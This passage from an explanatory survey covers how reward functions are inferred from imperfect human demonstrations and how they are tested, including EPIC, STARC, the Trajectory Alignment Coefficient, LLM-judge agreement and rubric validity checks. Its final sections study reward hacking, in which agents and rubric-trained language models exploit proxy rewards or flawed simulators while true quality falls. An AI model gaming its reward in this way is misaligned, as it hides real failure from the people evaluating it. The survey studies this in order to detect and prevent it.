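One reply is that we know a lot about how people go wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that using this knowledge is the way forward. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough.

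A separate test could measure how far off the estimates are for the driver who exaggerates risks. Suppose the driver bets money on how often various accidents happen. If we assume that the driver wants to win, we can infer the driver's estimates from the bets and compare them with the actual rates. The program can then correct for the error when it interprets the driving.

Researchers have designed IRL methods that account for particular human errors. Owain Evans and colleagues modelled people who plan only a short way ahead or give too much weight to the near future, and inferred these biases together with the person's preferences. According to Skalse and Abate, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in experiments that a wrong model of the person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves.

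In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead of specifying them. One version learned the planner from examples in which the reward was known, and another started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann called an early draft of this work a promising first try. Skalse and Abate report that the work reached a less encouraging conclusion, that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

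Looking at how a decision was made might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have calculated that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. She makes the same call in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. Reading the procedure in Alice's head would show which reward she has, but only if we knew what each part of it stood for.

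Paul Christiano has objected more generally to treating human error as a detail to fill in later. A program that predicts people accurately can match their performance. To exceed it, the program has to identify which of their actions were mistakes, and more accurate prediction does not provide that information.

I think outside knowledge is clearly enough to dismiss the anti-rational driver, and probably enough to correct well-studied errors such as misjudging probabilities. It helps less when experts disagree about what counts as an error. A surgeon who avoids a risky operation may be overreacting to a recent death or giving proper weight to the patient's fear. Telling which requires a view about how the surgeon ought to decide.

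### How wrong can the model be?

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate also ask which errors each of the three standard models can tolerate.

The optimal model allows no departure from the behaviour it assumes. The Boltzmann-rational model allows more if the aim is only to find the best policy. The person must take every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, but the other probabilities can follow any pattern. Suppose someone takes the best of three routes on half of all trips, the worst on 30% out of habit, and the middling one on 20%. The program will identify the best route but rank the other two the wrong way round.

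Getting the whole ranking right is harder. With the Boltzmann-rational and entropy-maximising models, only a mistake about the noise level leaves the ranking unchanged, because it multiplies every reward by the same number.

Even this tolerance can disappear once the program uses an anchor. If the program assumes a noise level of 10 when the right value is 5, it will infer that driving is worth 8 instead of 4 to the driver who drives on 69% of trips at a 10% risk. Doubling both the value of arriving and the crash penalty wouldn't change the agent's best choices. But if the anchor fixes the value of arriving at 10, the crash penalty must be 10 instead of 50. The agent will then drive at a 20% risk, when it should park.

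None of the three models is robust to mistakes about the discount factor or about how the world responds to actions. Suppose a patient can have relief worth 10 now or a recovery worth 15 ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95, the recovery is worth only about 9 today, so the patient chooses relief. A program that assumes a factor of 0.99 will infer from this choice that the recovery itself is worth at most about 11. Researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily, and there is evidence that people don't discount at a constant rate.

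Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny mistake of either sort can lead to a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. This is again a worst case, and anchors make it much less likely. If a driver refuses to drive at a 20% risk, the crash penalty is at least 40. A program that estimates the risk at 19% will put the minimum at about 43, which does little harm.

A further theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those caused by limited data. For any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from opposite rewards. The proof uses rewards close to zero, which describe people who hardly care either way. Someone who slightly prefers driving might drive on 50.02% of trips, while someone who slightly prefers parking might drive on 49.98%, and no realistic amount of data would distinguish them. Skalse and Abate acknowledge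 that such rewards are unlikely in practice, so this result is less worrying than the ones about discounting and dynamics.

### What the expert saw and the record omits

A program can also go wrong because the expert knew something that is missing from the data. Suppose half of all trips are on dry roads with a 5% risk and half are on icy roads with a 20% risk. The driver has a crash penalty of 50, sees the ice and always chooses correctly, but the data don't include whether the road was icy.

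In the program's data, the driver drives on half of all trips for no apparent reason, so the program infers that driving and parking are equally good. If it is given the average risk of 12.5%, it will calculate a crash penalty of 70. If it estimates the risk from the trips the driver actually made, 5% of which ended in a crash, it will calculate a penalty of 190. More data of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong answer.

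Medical records often leave out information that doctors act on. A doctor may choose a stronger drug because a patient looks unwell, which the record doesn't show. Patients who get the drug then die more often because they were sicker to begin with, and a program might infer from the record that the doctor cares little about survival.

The program may also be mistaken about which options the expert had. If someone leaves the car at home because of a flat tyre, a program that doesn't know about the tyre may wrongly treat the choice as evidence of their view about crashes. According to Skalse and Abate, Rachel Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic for the inferred reward. Luca Viano and colleagues designed an IRL algorithm that is meant to cope better when the program is wrong about the environment's dynamics. Skalse and Abate assume in their theorems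 that the state is fully visible, and leave hidden information to future work.

### Learning from experts who are all imperfect

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only a limit on how much reward each person loses through mistakes, not a model of how people make them.

Let $d_k$ be the discounted share of time that demonstrator $k$ spends on each combination of state and action. As with feature counts, the expected return under a reward $r$ is proportional to $r \cdot d_k$. Someone declares a number $\varepsilon_k$, the most by which this demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. The program keeps every reward that satisfies

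$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k$$

for all the demonstrators, where the maximum is over everything an agent could do. These rewards form the feasible set, which a linear program can search.

Two bad drivers illustrate this, a reckless one who always drives and a timid one who never does. As before, half of all trips carry a 5% crash risk and half a 20% risk, and arriving is worth 10 points and parking 0. If the crash penalty $C$ is between 40 and 190, the best policy is to drive only when the risk is 5%. Compared with that policy, the reckless driver scores on average $0.1C - 4$ fewer points per trip, and the timid driver $4.75 - 0.025C$ fewer.

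Now suppose we learn that the reckless driver falls short by at most 1 point and the timid driver by at most 3.5. The first limit means that the crash penalty $C$ is at most 50, and the second means that it is at least 50. Together they show that $C$ is exactly 50, even though both people drive badly.

Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the feasible set can only shrink or stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that, with rewards scaled to add up to 1, the set must shrink if the new demonstrator's declared error is below the share of time they spend on new combinations of state and action, divided by the number of combinations already seen. For a person who spends 20% of the time on new combinations after 100 have been seen, the limit is 0.002. This is demanding, but the set may shrink even when the condition does not hold.

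Two further theorems give conditions under which the remaining rewards lead to the right behaviour. The first applies if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to optimal and their declared errors are small. The second requires no near-optimal demonstrator, and covers cases like the two drivers. It instead requires that, for each badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's record counts against it. The declared error must also be almost exactly right under some reward that makes the optimal policy best, because a generous limit would allow wrong rewards to remain.

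As with Ng and Russell's method, some of the feasible rewards are useless, such as one that scores everything the same. The program therefore picks the feasible reward that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be worse, such as acting at random.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, which move an agent to another square. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, where zero is ideal. In one version, each demonstrator knew how to use a single portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to reward whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. In another version, each successive demonstrator knew more portals,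 and the last knew all 20. The shortfall then fell to 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with maximum-entropy IRL.

The researchers also tried the method on a small language model that scored chains of arithmetic operations. Each of five demonstrators got one operation right and the other four wrong. With all five, the learned scores ranked a perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 75% of the time. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32% across different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than guessing. Nobody trained a model on these scores, and both tests used artificial demonstrators on tasks with known answers.

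### Who can say how imperfect an expert is?

The recovery theorems depend on the declared error limits. A limit that is too generous leaves a wide range of possible rewards. With limits of 2 and 3.75 for the two drivers, the crash penalty could be anything from 40 to 60. A limit that is too strict is worse, because it can exclude the true reward. With limits of 0.5 and 4, the range is 38 to 45, which looks precise but excludes the correct value of 50. If no reward satisfies all the limits, the researcher at least learns that something is wrong.

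It is hard to see where accurate limits would come from when nobody knows the best strategy. The reckless driver falls short by $0.1C - 4$ points, so anyone who says this is at most 1 is also saying that the penalty for a crash is at most 50. The method can combine such judgements from many people and check whether they are consistent, but people must still judge how bad a crash is, which is the number the program was supposed to infer.

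Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown. They suggest starting with generous limits and gradually tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. In the grid, they used 0.1 for every demonstrator and the method worked well, so approximate limits may sometimes be enough. But they could confirm this because they knew the optimal policy. Tuning the limits on validation data also requires a way to tell good performance from bad.

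Partial limits on the error are available in practice. A hospital can compare its death rate with that of the best hospitals treating similar patients, and a regulator can compare drivers' crash rates. Each comparison covers only one outcome, and even the best hospital may be far from the best possible. A limit on the overall error would also have to include and weight pain, cost and the patient's wishes.

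Asking experts to rate one another is easier, but they may all make the same mistake. Doctors practised bloodletting for centuries, and a panel of them would probably have rated a colleague who bled patients in the approved way as close to optimal. A program that took its limits from those ratings would have kept only rewards under which bloodletting was close to optimal.

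## Testing a reward without a known right answer

Somebody has to decide whether a reward is good enough to train on, but in driving or medicine there is no true reward to compare it with. The available tests use a substitute, such as the behaviour of a trained agent, another reward, a person's ranking of outcomes or a panel's view of what matters. If the panel were doctors who all believed in bloodletting, any test that relied on their opinion would be misleading, whether an expert wrote the reward or a program inferred it.

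### Watching a trained agent

The usual test is to train an agent on the reward and look at how the agent behaves. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and point out that it can lead people to reject a good reward or accept a bad one.

A good reward can fail the test because the learning algorithm did a poor job. One way to check is to calculate the return of a behaviour that everybody agrees is better than the agent's. Suppose a trained car stays parked when the crash risk is 5%, although its passengers would want it to drive. If the crash penalty is 50, driving has an expected return of 7, so the algorithm failed to maximise the reward. If the penalty is 500, driving has an expected return of -15.5, so the algorithm worked and the reward is wrong. This check only works when somebody can name a better behaviour,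 which is easy for a parked car but harder for a treatment plan.

A bad reward can also pass the test. In Gleave and colleagues' example, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Passing therefore shows that observers did not object to the behaviour one algorithm produced in one environment. Observers can also miss things, as the raters of simulated robots did when a camera could not show force or contact.

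An easier test is to check how often a learned reward correctly predicts comparisons that were not in its training data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that a high score guarantees accuracy only on similar data. An agent that maximises the reward will move away from those data, towards behaviour that the reward overrates.

### Measuring the distance to another reward

If a trusted reward exists, a program can compare the new reward against it without training an agent. Subtracting one reward's values from the other's does not work, because doubling every reward creates a large difference but changes no behaviour, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs differ very little but lead to opposite behaviour.

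Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC, first removes differences that don't matter. It replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from a broad range. If someone has added a potential to the reward, it appears in both the first term and the average, and cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over many transitions and converts it into a distance:

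$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward instead of the other, even in an environment with different dynamics. This guarantee requires that the transitions used for the comparison cover what the agents will do. The limit is also loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is at least 1,600 times the product of the distance and the overall size of the rewards.

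STARC is a family of distances that also use the environment's transition probabilities. Shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes does not affect these distances if the average reward stays the same. They give both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, and Skalse and colleagues prove that any other distance that gives both limits agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

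To see the difference in the car example, suppose half of all trips carry a 5% crash risk, half carry 20%, and the true crash penalty is 50. The table compares two wrong penalties. The EPIC calculation weights the three outcomes equally. The STARC calculation uses one simple member of the STARC family, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Crash penalty in the tested reward | True points lost per trip | EPIC distance | STARC distance |
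|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (always drives) | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 500 (never drives) | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

EPIC rates the penalty of 500 as much closer to the true reward, even though that penalty does more harm on these trips. This is because EPIC compares how the outcomes are scored and ignores how likely each one is. STARC compares what driving is worth at each level of risk, so it ranks the two rewards correctly. EPIC leaves out how likely the outcomes are so that the same comparison can be used in a city where the risks are different or unknown.

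Neither distance can be calculated without the true penalty of 50. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a reference reward once, from a large set of human judgements, and using it to test rewards that take less effort to build. If that is impossible, they suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and looking for clusters of similar rewards, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. That is reasonable if the methods make unrelated errors. If the rewards were all learned from the same doctors, a cluster may only reflect what those doctors believe.

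### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* replaces the reference reward with a person's ranking of outcomes. Its measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, takes every pair that the person has ranked and checks whether the reward gives the same order:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from -1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

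A cautious stakeholder ranks four options from best to worst: a certain arrival, staying parked, a drive with a 10% crash risk and a certain crash. With a crash penalty of 50, the risky drive is worth 4, so the reward ranks it above parking. The reward and the stakeholder agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the score is $(5-1)/6 = 0.67$. With a penalty of 90, the risky drive and parking tie, and the score is $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} = 0.91$. With a penalty of 100, they agree on all six pairs and the score is 1.

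A penalty of 5 also scores 0.67, and a penalty of 10 million also scores 1. The coefficient counts how many pairs the reward ranks correctly and ignores the margin in each pair, so it depends on which options somebody chose to include. Adding a drive with a one-in-a-million risk of a crash would give penalties of 100 and 10 million different scores. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* advises choosing varied behaviour, for instance from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, the grid with food and water described earlier, scores based on 12 trajectories closely tracked scores based on 1,200. A dozen ordinary drives would be less informative about crashes, since they would probably include none.

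Two rewards that differ only in shaping and rescaling get the same coefficient, provided that the behaviours being compared share the same distribution of starting states.

### Two studies with reward designers

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards. Eleven reinforcement-learning practitioners saw a ranking of 12 Hungry Thirsty trajectories, described as an expert's, and repeatedly chose which of two rewards better matched the ranking. Without the coefficient, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. With it, they picked that reward 93% of the time. The researchers report this as a 41% increase in success, and 82% of participants found the help most useful in the versions that included the coefficient.

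The "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, so participants in effect saw how well each reward agreed with the right answer. The study shows that practitioners can use a measure of this agreement, and that they struggle to judge a reward just by reading it. It cannot show what happens when the ranking itself is doubtful. The comparison also left out the time needed to produce a ranking.

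In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task: adjusting eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and chose the better of two clips 148 times, and participants saw 15 of these choices. Everyone could see the return their weights gave to each clip, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. Perceived workload was also 30% lower among the six.

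With groups this small, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The coefficient also did little to shorten the work. People who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for people without it.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore tried having a program maximise the coefficient. Counting pairs gives a learning algorithm no gradient to follow, so they replaced the count with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

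$$\tilde\sigma = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y\,\tanh\bigl(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\bigr)\bigr]$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two behaviours, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and -1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to the difference in returns. When the reward gets a comparison badly wrong, the gradient of the usual Bradley-Terry loss stays large, while that of Soft-TAC falls to nearly zero. A few mistaken answers therefore distort the reward less under Soft-TAC.

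In the racing game Gran Turismo, the researchers labelled pairs of laps by which was faster and learned a single weight, for progress along the track. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and drivers whose best laps averaged 271 seconds, compared with 0.5 and 278 seconds for the usual loss. On the landing task, agents succeeded 70% of the time with Soft-TAC and 50% with the usual loss, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents trained with the environment's own reward succeeded every time.

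Ignoring comparisons that don't fit is sensible if they are careless mistakes. But in medicine, a comparison might not fit because the doctor noticed something that the reward's features leave out, and such comparisons are the most worth investigating. A developer who trains on the coefficient also needs new comparisons to test the reward, because a reward fitted to 148 comparisons should score well on those same 148.

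The coefficient measures how closely a reward reproduces a person's stated preferences. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that it may mislead designers if those preferences don't reflect what the person believes. A reward that exactly reproduced sincere but mistaken preferences would also get the maximum score of 1.

### When judges agree

For rubric rewards, developers often cite agreement between language-model judges as evidence that the scores are sound. Agreement is harder to interpret than it looks. If 93% of answers meet a criterion, a judge that marks every answer as met will be right 93% of the time without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

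$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a case like this from chemistry exams, where a judge matched the human grader on 93% of answers for one criterion but had a kappa of 0.

They also had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, mark research reports written by three AI systems. Experts had written 931 criteria for 65 questions and weighted each criterion from 1 to 3. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.48 on nice-to-have criteria, 0.57 on supporting points and 0.53 on core findings, so it was not highest on the criteria that counted most. On the core criteria for the highest-scoring system, kappa fell to 0.31. In three quarters of all disagreements,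 Gemini marked a criterion as met and Claude did not.

Both judges nevertheless put the three systems in the same order overall. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*. Three judges scored writing by 32 models on 100 tasks. Their rankings of the models had a correlation of about 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. Agreement on rankings is enough for a leaderboard, but training requires agreement on individual answers because the model receives a reward for each one. The judges also tended to agree less about the better models' answers, which are the ones that matter late in training.

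Song and colleagues then asked where the agreement came from. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation between judges averaged 0.24. It rose to 0.62 when the judges were given the same five headings, such as content and style, but still wrote their own criteria. On this basis, they attribute 62% of the agreement to the shared format.

That figure should be interpreted cautiously, because two judges with different rubrics are assessing different things. Some disagreement is therefore natural, and common headings may simply lead them to assess the same thing. The experiment covered answers from only two models and had no human scores to show which version was more accurate. It does show that a high correlation between judges using one rubric doesn't establish whether another reasonable rubric would give the same result.

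In a more worrying example from Song and colleagues, judges gave over 9 out of 10 to a business pitch for a private tutoring company in China, praising its format and growth figures, although China had banned that kind of business in 2021. When the judges first had to write down what they knew about the subject, Claude lowered its score to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini stayed at 9.9. The judges stopped agreeing as some of them judged the pitch better. Across subjects, the same step increased agreement in education and academic writing, where professional standards exist, and slightly reduced it in literature.

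### Checks borrowed from educational testing

Exam designers distinguish reliability from validity. An exam is reliable if repeated marking gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, which is called the construct (for example, "quality of medical advice"). Rao and Callison-Burch write of their own reliability tools that "consistency cannot establish construct validity".

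Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, apply validity checks to rubrics directly, before any judge has used them. The simplest is the content validity ratio, which dates from 1975. Each member of a panel of $N$ experts says whether a criterion is essential. If $n_e$ say yes, then

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if everyone considers the criterion essential, 0 if exactly half do and -1 if nobody does. With a panel of five, four votes give 0.6.

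The ratio can also be used to test the weights. One check is whether criteria with larger weights also have higher ratios. Another is to calculate how much of the score an answer could keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If the panel considers only the ambulance essential, the earlier chest-pain rubric passes the first check perfectly. The second check shows that the rubric is flawed, because an answer that never mentions the ambulance can still keep more than half of the score.

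Aich and colleagues ran these checks on 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional work and command-line computing tasks. They could compare weights with panel votes for 48 of the rubrics, and 10 of those generally gave larger weights to the less essential criteria. On average, an answer could fail an essential criterion and still keep 95% of the score. This is likely with long rubrics because each criterion carries a small share of the total.

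The panels consisted of five experts simulated by GPT-5.5. In the 10 "backwards" rubrics, therefore, a language model disagreed with the human expert who set the weights, and the human may sometimes have been right. A developer could ask real specialists the same questions, and they would only have to say whether each criterion is essential.

Another check is to mix the rubric's criteria with decoys, such as generic statements about quality and criteria from a neighbouring field, and have the panel rate how relevant each one is to the task. If the panel rates the decoys as relevant as the real criteria, either the rubric isn't specific to its task or the panel can't tell the difference.

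To test whether such checks detect real faults, the researchers damaged good rubrics in known ways, such as by deleting, duplicating or merging criteria. A simple classifier used the changes in 17 measurements to identify which of eight kinds of damage a rubric had, and was right 75% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 read the rubric and named the fault correctly 57% of the time. The comparison favours the classifier because it also had measurements of the undamaged original.

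Some of the checks would make poor targets for optimisation. Merging several criteria into one makes a rubric harder to mark reliably, but it raises the criteria's average relevance because each one covers more of the task. A program that wrote rubrics to maximise average relevance would learn to merge all its criteria.

### Why a reward that passes can fail later

All of these tests examine a limited set of behaviours, and a stronger agent can find others. Suppose the true crash penalty is 50 but the reward sets it at 5. Half of all trips are on dry roads with a 5% crash risk, and half are on ice with a 20% risk. A weak agent has learned to drive on dry roads but cannot pull away on ice, so it stays parked there. This is the best behaviour under the true penalty, so the reward passes, and the agent earns 3.5 true points per trip. With more training on the same reward, it learns to drive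 on ice as well. Its proxy score rises from 4.6 to 8.1, and its true score falls to 2.5.

In 2022, Pan and colleagues published an early experimental study of this kind of failure, which examined plausible proxy rewards in several environments. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* cites the study on the danger that agents exploit shortcuts instead of doing the task. Language models trained on rubrics have since shown the same pattern, with their scores still rising after independent measures of quality had begun to fall.

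In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if it never ranks a truly worse policy above a better one. They prove that if the agent may use any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

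A proxy reward can rank a few test policies correctly and still differ from the true reward. Suppose a car can stay parked, take a road with a 5% crash risk or take one with a 20% risk. The true crash penalty is 50 and the proxy's is 150. Both rewards rank the safer road first, parking second and the riskier road last, so a test on these three policies would not reveal the difference. A fourth policy, choosing between the two roads by coin flip, would reveal it. The roads' true returns are 7 and -2, so the coin flip has an expected return of 2.5, which is better than parking. Under the proxy the returns are 2 and -22, so the expected return is -10, which is worse than parking. Expected returns always average in this way, so any two rewards that make different trade-offs will rank some mixture differently.

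The result is less bleak for a fixed list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a corrected version of the theorem, under which a finite list always allows some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, unless the policies' patterns of behaviour all lie on a single line. This applies to people choosing among a few policies they have already inspected, but not to an agent still in training. The same paper proves a similar impossibility for agents trained in an imperfect learned simulator, and finds no matching guarantee for finite lists in that case. When a reward is tested in such a simulator, an agent can therefore exploit the simulator as well as the reward.

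Since almost every proxy is hackable in this sense, the definition can't separate a good proxy from a terrible one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical standard. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward on the behaviour that this policy produces. Reward hacking then means that an agent trained on the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true reward:

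$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

In the example with ice, a careful human who parks on ice earns 3.5 points per trip and the fully trained agent earns 2.5, so the agent is reward hacking. If the base policy were never to drive, which earns 0, the agent would not count as reward hacking. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this definition to prove a guarantee for their method of repairing rewards. They note that this guarantee is less strict than a guarantee of unhackability.

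The formula still contains the true reward. But doctors or safety regulators can at least try to judge whether an agent is worse than current practice, whereas nobody can check every pair of policies.

### What the tests can do together

These tests cover some of one another's gaps. Before training, a designer can apply the sanity checks from the driving research and calculate the alignment coefficient on outcomes that experts have ranked. Those outcomes should include rare disasters and results that no current agent can achieve, because a stronger agent might produce either. In the example with ice, asking someone to compare parking with driving at a 20% risk would have exposed the faulty penalty before the agent learned to drive on it. For a rubric, specialists can vote on which criteria are essential before a judge marks any answers.

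After training, people who don't know which reward produced which agent can compare each agent with current practice. Training with a second algorithm helps show whether a fault comes from the reward. It is also useful to leave some outcome out of the reward and use it only for checking, as *medR* does with survival in sepsis. Each large improvement in the agent requires new comparisons, since earlier ones may not cover what it can now do.

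When a reward fails one of these tests, its designer has a specific problem to fix. Passing them all is weaker evidence, because every test that doesn't use a known reward eventually relies on someone's judgement of which outcomes are better. Held-out outcomes such as survival reduce this reliance, but someone still has to decide how much survival matters relative to avoiding pain or disability. Suppose one panel would let a car drive at a 10% crash risk and another would not. A crash penalty of 50 could score a perfect 1 against the first panel's rankings and a penalty of 150 could do the same against the second's, but none of these tests could show which panel was right.
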